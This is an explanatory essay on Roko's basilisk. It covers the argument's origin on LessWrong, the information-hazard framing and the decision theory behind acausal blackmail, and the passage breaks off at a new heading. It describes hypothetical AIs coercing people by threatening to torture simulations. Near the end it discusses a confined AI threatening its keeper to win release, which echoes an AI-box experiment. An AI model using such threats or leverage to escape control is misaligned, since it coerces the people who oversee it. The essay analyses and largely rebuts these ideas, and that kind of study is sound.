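# Roko's Basilisk and the Claim That Arguments About Future AI Can Harm Those Who Hear Them

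## What is Roko's basilisk, and how can an idea harm the person who hears it?

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who knew what was at stake and did too little to help. On 23 July 2010, a user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. If the argument were sound, only people who knew about the threat would be in danger, because an AI could gain nothing by threatening those who had never heard of it. Reading the argument would therefore put a person at risk. The name comes from the use of "basilisk" to mean an idea or image that supposedly harms whoever takes it in. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from the forum for about five years, during which it became widely known elsewhere.

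### What Roko wrote

Roko wrote for readers who already knew the forum's main concerns. One was superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and his research organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought such a system might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, unless its makers gave it human values. Yudkowsky called an AI with the right values "Friendly", though the term did not mean that it would be pleasant to any particular person. He had proposed that its goal be coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning whatever humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, written by critics of LessWrong, Yudkowsky had described CEV as obsolete in 2004, but people were still discussing it as a plan for Friendly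 AI in 2010.

The post followed one from the day before, in which Roko wrote that altruists who believed the Singularity Institute was doing the most important work in the world struggled to give it everything they had without feeling guilty about neglecting the people they loved. Some donors, he wrote, had partners who threatened to leave them over how much of the couple's money they were giving away. In the post of 23 July, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", Roko proposed a way out and raised the threat from a future AI in the process.

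Roko worried about what could happen even if the development of AI goes well and a single superintelligence with humanity's values ends up in charge (a "singleton", in the forum's language). Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that this AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and to precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that one may later have no reason to perform. The punishment would be meant to make donors in 2010 who expected it give more, which would make the good outcome more likely.

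In Roko's scenario, people who ignored existential risk would wake up to "a world of fun and plenty". The "living hell" would be for people who already gave money to reduce existential risk but didn't give enough, and Roko suggested "the least generous half" of them as an example. Giving more out of worry would not make a donor safe. Roko thought the AI would be even more likely to want to punish somebody who reasoned this way, presumably because such a person has shown that threats work on them. He also wondered whether merely asking oneself the question made punishment more likely.

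An AI with humanity's values might punish people in this way to hasten its own creation, because delay would mean more deaths. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence might be able to save most of them. On that reckoning, creating the AI a week earlier would save about a million lives, and the suffering of some reluctant donors would seem small by comparison. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. According to RationalWiki, the AI might simulate the people concerned to predict what they would do, then punish the simulated people for it in order to influence the originals.

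Roko's proposed way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate all the winnings to AI research. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so a version of the buyer wins and donates a very large sum. Roko thought this would count as keeping one's side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

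RationalWiki traces parts of Roko's argument to Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, who posted in February 2010 about a confined AI that tries to get out by telling its keeper that the keeper may be one of its simulations. In March, Armstrong introduced the phrase "acausal blackmail" for a threat that works only because its target predicts it, without any message from the threatener. By July, people at the Singularity Institute, where Roko was an intern, were discussing something like the basilisk among themselves.

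### What the popular version changes

Most people meet the argument in a simpler form. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) gives a typical summary, in which a benevolent future AI could coerce you into helping to build it by threatening to clone you and torture the clone. In this version, the AI demands help with building it instead of money for reducing existential risk, and it threatens anybody who has heard of the idea, not just half-hearted donors. Some retellings also drop the AI's benevolence. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, quotes a Business Insider article whose moral was that "you better help the robots make the world a better place", since otherwise the robots would kill you.

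The larger change is to the conclusion, which the popular version turns into a recruiting pitch: the AI will torture you if you do not help, so you should help. Bensinger points out that Roko argued the opposite. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates than to increase donations, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not use negative incentives against people working to reduce existential risk.

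Bensinger traces the confusion to the conditional form of Roko's claim, which was that if people build an AI of this kind, it will punish those who gave too little. Someone who accepts this claim and assumes that such an AI is coming will conclude that they had better give money, while someone who accepts it but finds the punishment monstrous will conclude that nobody should build the AI. Critics who heard only the conditional thought that Roko himself, or Yudkowsky's organisation, was demanding money. That is a much more serious charge than hosting a bad argument, and Bensinger could find no example of anyone using the basilisk to raise money.

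Bensinger's correction is right about Roko's position but slightly oversimplifies the post. The remedy in the post was the lottery scheme, which was meant to free individual donors from the threat and would not have changed the AI's design. The call for a different design came in the comments. Roko did offer the argument as a reason not to build an AI with CEV as its goal, but someone who read only the post could have come away mainly with a threat and an eccentric way to avoid it. RationalWiki also compares the basilisk to "a futurist version of Pascal's wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, but the same article acknowledges that Roko partly meant to expose a flaw in CEV.

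### The premises

Roko wrote densely and left several steps for his readers to fill in. Set out in order, the argument needs all of the following.

1. People will one day build a superintelligence, and it will be powerful enough to run the world's affairs alone.
2. Its makers will succeed in giving it humanity's values, in the form of CEV or something close to it.
3. An AI with those values will accept the torture of some people as the price of an earlier or more certain good outcome.
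4. The AI will be able to find out who knew about existential risk and how much each of them gave.
5. The AI will be able to punish these people, either in person or by simulating them, and people today have reason to care about what happens to their simulations.
6. People today can foresee the AI's policy well enough for it to affect what they do.
7. The AI will carry out the punishment even though, by then, the donations it wanted lie in the past.
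8. People who foresee the threat do better to comply than to refuse.

The many-worlds interpretation is not on the list because only the lottery scheme depends on it. Rejecting that interpretation rules out the lottery as a way to escape the threat, but it doesn't remove the threat itself.

Yudkowsky objected to the premise that a Friendly AI would torture people. In a reply that RationalWiki reproduces, he put the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it to exist at "~0", and added that if he ever expected this of some design, he would build a different AI. The premise is also in tension with the idea that a Friendly AI would act on what people would want on reflection. Few people want an AI to torture those who donated too little, so the more faithfully it reflects their considered values, the less likely it is to do so. Roko has to assume that those values would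 turn out to be strictly arithmetical, so that saving enough lives would justify any harm.

Roko had some reason to expect this. Yudkowsky himself had argued at length that one should torture a single person for fifty years if this would spare a sufficiently large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. A reader who took that essay as a sample of how a CEV-guided machine would think could fairly easily reach Roko's conclusion. But one philosopher's verdict on a thought experiment is far from a forecast of what all of humanity would endorse, and Roko gave no argument connecting the two.

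Someone could drop this part of the argument and keep the rest by replacing the Friendly AI with any superintelligence that wants to have existed sooner. Then nobody has to show that human values permit torture. Popular versions often make this change without comment. Yudkowsky later explained that he had regarded the part about CEV as a red herring from the start and was concerned about the whole family of similar scenarios. But anyone who makes this change has to give the new AI a different motive for caring about the year 2010. Roko's AI would care because people were dying while it did not exist.

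RationalWiki objects to the premise about records on the grounds that an accurate simulation of a person would need an enormous amount of data that would no longer exist, and that no one could recover without reversing entropy, the physical tendency of order to decay. This objection seems decisive for people who died centuries before the AI arrived, but it has less force for someone who donated in 2010, left bank records and ten years of forum posts, and might still be alive when the AI arrived. The AI could establish that such a person knew about existential risk and gave five per cent of their income without simulating anyone. Predicting how that person would have responded to a threat is much harder, and it matters for whether the threat could have worked.

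RationalWiki also argues that the threat depends on a particular view of personal identity. Yudkowsky held that a perfect copy of you is you, and that you should care about it exactly as you care about yourself. On any other view, the article claims, torturing a copy doesn't punish the original, so the AI has no reason to do it. But the threat depends on Yudkowsky's view only if the target dies before the AI exists and cares about nobody else. Roko was writing about "current existential risk reducers", many of whom could hope to live to see the good outcome, and a living person can be punished without being copied. Many people would also make some sacrifice to prevent the torture of a being exactly like themselves, whatever they think about identity, just as they would for a stranger.

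The remaining questions are whether anyone can foresee such a policy, whether the AI would follow through on it, and whether giving in would be wise. These belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose, and Roko relied on unusual answers that had developed on LessWrong.

### Where the name comes from

In European legend the basilisk is a serpent that kills with its gaze. The modern sense of the word comes from "BLIT", a short story by the British science fiction writer David Langford, published in the magazine Interzone in 1988. According to the encyclopedia article *BLIT (short story)*, a terrorist named Robbo goes around a mostly Asian part of town at night, spray-painting walls with a stencilled image called the Parrot, which kills anyone who sees it. He protects himself with "shatter-goggles", which break up his vision like a kaleidoscope. The police catch him at the door of a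 gay pub, and four of them die when they look at the stencil.

Langford's premise is that the mind resembles a computer and that some inputs will crash it. One such input is an image that triggers thoughts the brain is physically or logically unable to think. Langford recalls with some amusement in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* that other novelists took up the idea. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, a character who suspects that spies are monitoring her terminal types a warning that she is about to display the "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk". The warning can frighten off a spy who believes it, whether or not she has such an image.

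A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, pointed out the likeness to "BLIT" in a comment on Roko's original post. For some months people called it "the Forbidden Post", and RationalWiki credits another user, cousin_it, with the first use of "Roko's basilisk", in early 2011.

The comparison makes Roko's argument seem more dangerous than it is. Langford's officers die just from looking at the Parrot, whereas Roko's reader has to follow several steps of reasoning, find them at least a little plausible and apply them to their own case. Someone who glances at the post without understanding it is unharmed. Any punishment would also have to come from a machine that does not yet exist.

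### Information hazards

Yudkowsky later defended the deletion by saying that people should not spread potential information hazards. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition: a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is an easy example. A more general idea can also be hazardous, because a capable physicist who has thought of using fission to make a bomb may then work out the details.

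Bostrom's definition covers only true information. He deliberately left out the harm that false information does because he thought many of its forms were obvious, as when someone takes a drug in the false belief that it does not cause cancer. On his definition, Roko's argument is an information hazard only if it is correct, or close enough to correct to put its readers in real danger. If one of its premises is false, the argument may still frighten people, as a hoax bomb warning does, but it falls outside the definition. People now use "information hazard" much more loosely, for almost any idea that upsets those who hear it. This makes it easy to assume that an idea must be at least partly true because it distresses people.

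In his paper, Bostrom named and illustrated several dozen kinds of hazard but did not try to establish how common or serious any of them is. The fact that the basilisk fits one of his categories is therefore not evidence that it has harmed anybody. But several of the mechanisms he describes match things people have said about Roko's post.

The closest match to Roko's reasoning is the commitment hazard, in which learning something weakens a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Bostrom's first example is blackmail. A blackmailer has no power over his target until she believes that he has compromising material, but when she learns of the threat "she is delivered into the extortionist's clutches". His second example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when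 to swerve, so a rational opponent who sees the blindfold will give way. Ignorance protects both the blackmailer's target and the blindfolded driver. Roko's reader is supposed to be in the position of a blackmail victim who has just learned of the threat. Before reading, they could not have responded to the AI's policy, so the AI had nothing to gain by threatening them.

For the blackmail in this example to work, the target only has to believe that the blackmailer has the material. If she believes a bluff, she will lose just as much money as if the threat were real.

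A knowing-too-much hazard arises when what people know makes them a target. Bostrom's main example is the 1932 death of Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, who apparently killed herself after a quarrel with him. A suicide would have been politically embarrassing, so officials attributed her death to appendicitis, which put the people who had found her body in grave danger. Two doctors declined to sign the false death certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in an allegedly unrelated trial. Bostrom also mentions the witch hunts and the Khmer Rouge's attempt to exterminate Cambodia's educated class. Roko's AI would choose its victims in a similar way, targeting only people who knew about existential risk. But Stalin's officials wanted to keep a secret, whereas Roko's AI would want people to have known about the risk and paid to reduce it.

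Both of these hazards require an adversary, but others in Bostrom's catalogue can arise from human fallibility alone. An ideological hazard is the risk that an idea will lead someone in a bad direction because it combines with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. Bostrom imagines a man called Bob who is committed to following all the commands in a certain scripture. The scripture contains the line "Thou shalt drink sea water", which Bob has not yet come across. If someone tells him about it, he will drink sea water and harm himself, even though what he heard was true.

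Bob's case shows that excluding falsehoods does not fully exclude false ideas, because a report of a false idea can be true. The commandment is false as moral advice, but the report that the scripture contains it is accurate. In the same way, "Roko has argued that a future AI may punish you" is true even if Roko's argument is worthless, and it could harm someone who already holds certain related beliefs. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* remarks that the typical person finds the whole idea absurd. But a reader who expects superintelligence within a lifetime, adds up welfare across populations and regards copies of themselves as themselves already holds most of the beliefs the argument depends on. The same post could therefore be a joke to one person and an ideological hazard to another. This is the best case for calling the basilisk an information hazard in Bostrom's sense while rejecting Roko's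 argument entirely.

Biasing hazards work through common flaws in human judgement. Bostrom cites an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number on the wheel gave higher estimates, though the wheel plainly had nothing to do with Africa. A reader of Roko's post may likewise start from the most extreme outcome it describes and adjust too little from there, but this is conjecture, since the experiment concerned numbers and not torture. Bostrom also warns, citing Yudkowsky, that knowing about biases can lead people deeper into error by giving them clever arguments against every objection. That warning fits LessWrong rather well. Someone who has learned to distrust the thought "this is ridiculous" has lost a common defence against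 absurd arguments.

Bostrom uses the term neuropsychological hazard for information that has bad effects because of how human brains in particular are built, effects that a more idealised mind would not suffer. Flickering lights and certain geometric patterns, the real-world counterparts of Langford's Parrot, can set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. In 1997 a Japanese cartoon episode with a strobe-lit explosion caused mild symptoms in 5 to 10 per cent of its viewers and sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance, though Bostrom notes that some of the cases may have been mass hysteria. Nothing suggests that an argument can act on the brain as a strobe light does. If an argument can exploit the brain's construction at all, it would have to do so more slowly, for example through a tendency to keep returning to a frightening thought.

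The simplest kind is the psychological reaction hazard, in which information makes people miserable. Bostrom describes a mother on her deathbed whose only son has been killed at war. If the letter with the news arrives before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but a forged letter would cause her the same despair. A vivid description such as "living hell" can also pose what Bostrom calls an "evocation hazard," because it can set off mental processes that the same facts in dry prose would not.

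If Roko was right, the danger comes from the AI itself, which will come to exist, hold to its policy, and make a person who read the post in 2010 suffer for having understood it and not given money. That danger depends only on whether the premises are true. But an argument can also harm people who believe it, dwell on it or act on it, even if the AI never exists. A believer may live in dread, or give away money they cannot spare. Even people who don't believe the argument can be harmed. RationalWiki reports that some people familiar with LessWrong's ideas suffered serious distress over basilisk-like thoughts while fairly sure that the problem was silly. A proof that the AI would never carry out its threat might do little for a person in that state, and their distress, however severe, is not evidence that the threat is real.

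## How could an AI that does not exist yet threaten someone today?

An ordinary blackmailer sends his demand before the victim decides whether to pay. Roko's AI could not send a demand to a donor in 2010, and by the time it could punish anyone, the donor would already have given the money or kept it. So the donor would have to work out the threat by predicting what the AI would do. The AI would also need a reason to punish people for a decision it could no longer change. Roko found that reason in an old dispute in decision theory about whether it makes sense to act for the sake of a prediction that somebody has already made.

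### Newcomb's problem

The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which a woman stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time in such cases put the million in box B only if she expected the woman to leave box A behind. The predictor has now gone, and the woman may take both boxes or only box B.

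Evidential decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. If the woman learned that she was going to take only box B, that would be excellent news, because the million would then almost certainly be inside. The sums on this view are:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

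Under causal decision theory, the standard theory among philosophers and economists, one should choose the act with the best effects. A causal decision theorist objects that these sums treat the woman's choice as if it could change what is in box B, which is already either full or empty. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Her choice cannot change *p*, so taking both is better by $1,000, whatever *p* is.

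Causal decision theorists know that people who reason like this usually get $1,000 while the others get a million. They usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that doing badly against a predictor who penalises rational people doesn't make someone less rational. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some problems are unfair in this way, but deny that Newcomb's problem is one of them. A predictor who rewarded only people who always pick the alphabetically first option would be unfair, and would give us no reason to choose alphabetically. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor considers only what the woman will do, not how she decides, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

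The predictor could be much less accurate than 99 per cent. On the evidential calculation, taking only box B has the higher expected value if her accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If she merely tosses a coin, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 on average and taking only box B is worth $500,000, so everybody should take both.

For the threat to work, the donor in 2010 has to play the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and the AI has to play the person choosing between the boxes. Readers may naturally reverse these roles because many tellings of the problem, including the one in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, make the predictor a superintelligent machine. But the donor moves first and acts on a prediction, as the predictor does when filling the boxes. The AI moves later and has to decide whether to punish people, at some loss to itself,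 because someone in the past predicted that it would. Punishing them is the AI's equivalent of leaving the $1,000 on the table.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy

The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman and her perfect psychological twin, who must each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

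A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, and nothing that happens in one room affects the other. The twin reasons the same way, so both end up with $1,000 when they could have had a million each. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin's choice standing in for the contents of box B.

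Cooperating seems sensible here because the woman and her twin will make the same choice, so if she defects, her twin will too. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would be good news.

Perfect twins are rare, so it matters a great deal whether similarity is enough. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* discusses a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people each reply with C or D. Each C gives the other nineteen players $2 each, while each D gives the player who sent it $5. If everyone chooses D, they get $5 each, and if everyone chooses C, they get $38 each. A lone D among nineteen Cs earns $43. The organiser tells the players that he chose them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

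Writing C costs a player $5, and each extra C from another player earns them $2. So for someone who accepts this way of reasoning, writing C is worthwhile if it is evidence that at least three more of the others have done the same. Oesterheld thinks it often would be among people so alike. But he adds that we usually know plenty about other people from observing them, and then our own choice is little further evidence of what they will do. He expects the idea to have few implications for dealings between people on Earth. Roko's argument needs much more than a group of like-minded players, since the AI and the donor would differ about as much as two reasoners can.

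### What logical decision theory changes

An agent who follows evidential decision theory gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but the theory has other problems. Suppose that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that the two are correlated only because an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this old example, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But refusing cannot remove the lesion if she has it, so most people think she is depriving herself for nothing.

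Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking. He used precommitment to argue that the two cases differ because the predictor, unlike the lesion, responds to how a person will choose. If a causal decision theorist could bind herself to take one box before the predictor predicts her choice, she would do so at once, because her promise would make the predictor fill the box. She would turn down the chance to bind herself never to smoke, because no promise affects the lesion.

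Logical decision theory is a family of theories built on this difference. They hold that a person should choose as if she were settling the output of every copy or accurate prediction of her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the woman and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, because both are working out the same sum, even though neither influences the other. Similarly, a good predictor has worked out in advance what the woman's reasoning leads to. When the woman imagines taking both boxes, she should therefore imagine that the predictor foresaw it and left box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence". It holds between twins and between a person and a good predictor, but not between a smoker and a lesion.

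Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the version Roko had in mind, came first. The cryptographer Wei Dai then proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do in each situation it might meet, instead of choosing one act at a time. Functional decision theory came later, in Yudkowsky's paper with Soares.

Choosing a policy matters most when the agent already knows the outcome. In a problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a passing driver who is very good at spotting liars will take her to the city only if she means to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, a causal decision theorist would keep the money. An evidential decision theorist would too, because she has already been rescued and paying would give her no new evidence about that. The driver can tell in advance that neither would pay,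 and leaves both in the desert. An agent who follows functional decision theory would pay, because she treats paying as part of what got her rescued, so the driver takes her to the city.

The standard versions of the theories therefore differ as follows.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes box B alone | Takes box B alone |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
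| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Refrains | Smokes |
| The traveller, once in the city | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays |

Roko's AI would be in the traveller's position. It would already know from its records who had donated, so it would learn nothing about donations by punishing someone. An AI using evidential decision theory would therefore have no more reason to punish than one using causal decision theory. Roko needed an AI that follows some form of logical decision theory and keeps to its policy even after seeing that a particular person did not donate.

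It is unclear how firmly such theories support any conclusion about a real AI. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* argues that Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory never constructs the theory, so nobody can determine what it would recommend in a given case. The 2017 paper is more precise, but the theory still needs an account of which things in the world depend on an agent's reasoning. This dependence is easy to identify for twins and calculators, but whether it holds between an AI and a person who has read about AI on a forum is the point in dispute.

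### Alice and Bob

The mechanism in Roko's story needs only two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob lives after Alice, perhaps long after she has made her choice. He is a computer program, and Alice has a complete copy of his source code, the written instructions that determine everything he does. She is certain that he will one day exist.

1. The code specifies that Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money and things she hates if she has not.
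2. Alice reads the code and so knows this about Bob before he exists.
3. She decides whether to leave the money. If she fears the punishment enough, she leaves it.
4. Bob comes into existence, finds out what she did, and acts as his code specifies.

Bob has sent Alice no message. His future conduct matters to her only because she can predict it, much as she could predict what one calculator will display by looking at another doing the same calculation.

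The threat works only if Bob really would carry it out. Suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob and he would lose 1 by punishing Alice. If he follows causal decision theory, then once Alice has failed to pay, he has nothing to gain by punishing her, so he leaves her alone. Alice can see in his code that he will reason like this, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows logical decision theory, he can compare policies instead. If his policy is to punish non-payers, Alice foresees this and pays, so he gets 100 without having to punish anybody, whereas a policy of leaving her alone gets him nothing.

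Real threats sometimes fail, so suppose the policy of punishing raises the chance that Alice pays from 10 per cent to 30 per cent. Bob then gains 20 on average and loses 0.7, because he has to punish her in the 70 per cent of cases in which she keeps the money. A rise of one percentage point would be enough to cover the cost of punishing her. But if the chance stays at 10 per cent whether or not he adopts the policy, he gains nothing from it and loses 0.9 on average, and no decision theory recommends the policy.

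The case requires that Alice can accurately predict what Bob will do, and that Bob's choice depends on her predicting it. He punishes her because, if he were not going to, she would have predicted that and known she was safe. (Alice must also be someone who gives in to such threats; whether it would be wiser to refuse is a separate question.) The first two conditions hold by stipulation when Alice has Bob's code in front of her, but Roko's readers had no code to examine.

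### Would the AI carry out the threat?

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why he thought the basilisk did not work. The most blatant obstacle, he wrote, was that a future agent would have no incentive to carry out the threat, because by then it "just expends resources at no gain to itself". Most people who hear the argument quickly think of this objection. It is decisive under causal decision theory, since nothing an AI does in 2050 can physically cause a donation in 2010.

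Philosophers had argued about acts of this sort long before Roko. In 1983 Gregory Kavka, who worked on nuclear deterrence, imagined a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the person is then free to change their mind. Kavka thought that a rational person could not win the money, because they would know that they would have no reason to drink by the afternoon, and so could not sincerely intend to. David Gauthier replied that drinking is rational if the intention to drink was part of the plan that made one's life go best. Kavka's view implies that the AI could not sincerely mean its threat, while Gauthier's allows that it might.

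Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted" to the punishment. Taken literally, this was impossible in 2010, because an AI that does not exist cannot commit to anything. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* points out that the word is a misnomer, since under logical decision theory the commitment can come after the prediction it is meant to influence. The AI only needs to be, once it exists, the kind of agent that would have made the commitment earlier if it could.

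A real AI might not be that kind of agent. An AI that started out with causal decision theory would have some reason to rewrite itself, just as the woman in Newcomb's problem would gladly bind herself before the prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that an AI improving itself on causal grounds will learn to do well only in Newcomb-like problems that begin in its future, where changing itself now can cause better predictions later. It has no causal reason to change how it responds to predictions made in its past. The paper treats this as a defect and looks for a better theory, but the same limit should reassure a reader of Roko's post, since every prediction made in 2010 lies in the AI's past. An AI could reach the basilisk's policy only if its makers gave it a logical decision theory or it adopted one for some other reason.

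Yudkowsky rejects causal decision theory and didn't base his case against the basilisk on it. He acknowledged that most of the arguments against mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also weaken the objection that punishment after the fact is pointless. That objection no longer applies if the AI follows a logical decision theory, but his other objections still apply.

The AI would do best if people believed its threat and it then punished no one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains most by defecting while the other cooperates in the expectation that she will too. For the basilisk, defecting would mean letting people believe in the torture without taking the trouble to inflict it. A person can rule this out only by knowing the AI well enough to tell whether it would punish people or would only appear to. Alice can do this because she has the code. Yudkowsky thought two AIs might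 also manage it if they knew each other very well and were both trying hard to cooperate.

Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me," had the knowledge needed to become a target deliberately. In his angry 2010 comment under Roko's post, he had similarly written that a superintelligence could have a motive to follow through on blackmail only if people thought about it in sufficient detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to do so had the detail, and was not sure that he had it himself. This explains how he could reject Roko's argument and still be alarmed by it. If the danger comes from predicting the AI too well, an argument that fails because people know too little might start to work if they learned more.

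One possible superintelligence would punish people who gave too little in 2010, and another would leave them alone. A woman who reads Roko's post in July 2010 sees the same words whichever one is eventually built, so she feels the same fear and gives the same amount of money. Her belief about the AI might be true, but it would be the same if the AI were different. She is like a calculator with 7336 painted on its screen, which shows the right answer to one sum without calculating anything. In Bob's terms, the chance that she pays doesn't depend on which policy he chooses. An AI would benefit from any extra money Roko's post brought in even if it punished nobody.

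A defender of the basilisk can reply that she doesn't need to understand everything about the AI. Someone who can't predict any of a strong chess program's moves can still predict that, other things being equal, it will give up a pawn rather than its queen. Perhaps the decision whether to punish non-donors depends on similarly simple reasoning, which would lead a human and a superintelligence to the same conclusion. And since punishing takes few resources and the stakes are high, even a slight dependence between the AI's policy and her belief might be enough, just as a predictor barely more accurate than a coin flip is enough in Newcomb's problem.

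This is the best reply to Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge, and it shows that he can't settle the matter by saying that superintelligences are complicated. But the chess case is easier, because we know the rules and have watched such programs play millions of times, while no one has seen a superintelligence decide what to do about old donations. Simple reasoning also leads to more than one answer. A person can reason that punishing makes the threat credible, or that punishing is a waste if people already believe the threat, but she can't find out which argument the AI will act on. No one has shown that the dependence the reply requires exists even to a slight degree.

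Roko's original AI faces a further difficulty because it is benevolent. Carrying out the punishment lowered Bob's payoff by 1, and an indifferent machine might lose only some electricity. A machine that shares human values also has to count the agony of the people it tortures as a harm. Roko thought that the lives saved by an earlier start would outweigh this harm, but they could do so only if the AI's policy really did bring about the earlier start. A humane AI that was unsure of this would have every reason not to torture anyone. Yudkowsky even suggested in 2010 that a Friendly AI might cancel the effects of anyone else's real blackmail to remove the incentive for it. A callous AI would not count its victims' suffering as a harm, but it has just as much reason to bluff and is no easier for people in 2010 to predict.

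Yudkowsky also wrote that he knew of other obstacles but was withholding them in case the ones he had described turned out to have a flaw. Readers can check the obstacles he described without trusting him, but they can't evaluate the ones he withheld, so those add nothing to the case against the basilisk.

### The hearer as a simulation

Some defenders of the argument suggest that the AI could threaten someone today because the person hearing the argument may already be one of its simulations. An article in The Conversation mentions that we may be living in a simulation created by the AI, which is punishing or rewarding us. A reader commenting under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* argues that you cannot tell whether you are the original person or a copy that the AI is about to torture. Since a perfect copy will make the same decision as the original, the reader concludes that you had better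 help build the AI in either case, and that it is mostly the copy who suffers if you don't.

This has a respectable parallel in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by running an exact simulation of the woman and seeing what it does. The woman in front of the boxes then can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she thinks the odds are even and wants the original to be rich, taking only box B has a 50 per cent chance of causing the predictor to fill it. That chance is worth $500,000 to her, compared with the $1,000 in box A, so even a causal decision theorist can take only box B.

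Adding simulations seems to make the basilisk's threat stronger. If the AI runs 999 simulations of a donor for every original, and the simulations and the original all have the same experiences, then anyone who has those experiences should put the chance of being simulated at 99.9 per cent. For a simulated donor, the AI already exists and can punish her in the ordinary way, while she is still there to fear it.

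But the argument depends on the figure of 999, which assumes that the AI runs the simulations. Newcomb's predictor has a reason to run hers, since she has not yet filled the boxes and needs to know what the woman will do. The AI has no such need, because by the time it can simulate donors from 2010, the real donors have made their choices and the AI already exists. Simulating them would use resources, and a simulated donation cannot fund real research. The AI would have a reason to do it only if its policy of simulating and punishing people had influenced the originals, which brings back the problem of whether they could have predicted that policy. The repair makes the threat more vivid for the hearer without giving the AI a better reason to carry it out.

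Another commenter on the same post, Owlmirror, noticed a tension in the motive Roko gave the AI. The AI is in a hurry because people are dying whom it could have saved. If it can recreate people from the past accurately, it can bring back the dead and has no need to hurry. If it can't, the person it tortures is not the donor. Owlmirror later noted that accurate copies might be possible only for people who are still alive or whose brains have been preserved. In that case the AI could both lose people through delay and punish some of those who remained. But most versions of the story have the AI recreate people who have died, and the objection is strong against those versions. The punishment is frightening only if you believe that a copy of you is you, and that belief implies that a copy of a dead person would be that person brought back to life.

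A confined AI that exists today, like the one Stuart Armstrong imagined in February 2010, could use the idea more effectively by threatening to torture simulations of its keeper. Unlike Roko's AI, it can speak to its keeper and gain from what he does next. A forum commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* recalls that a person playing the AI in an experiment once won release with a similar argument, but gives no details. However, the AI would gain just as much by bluffing, and the threat itself would give the keeper evidence that the AI is dangerous.

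### Versions that need no strange decision theory

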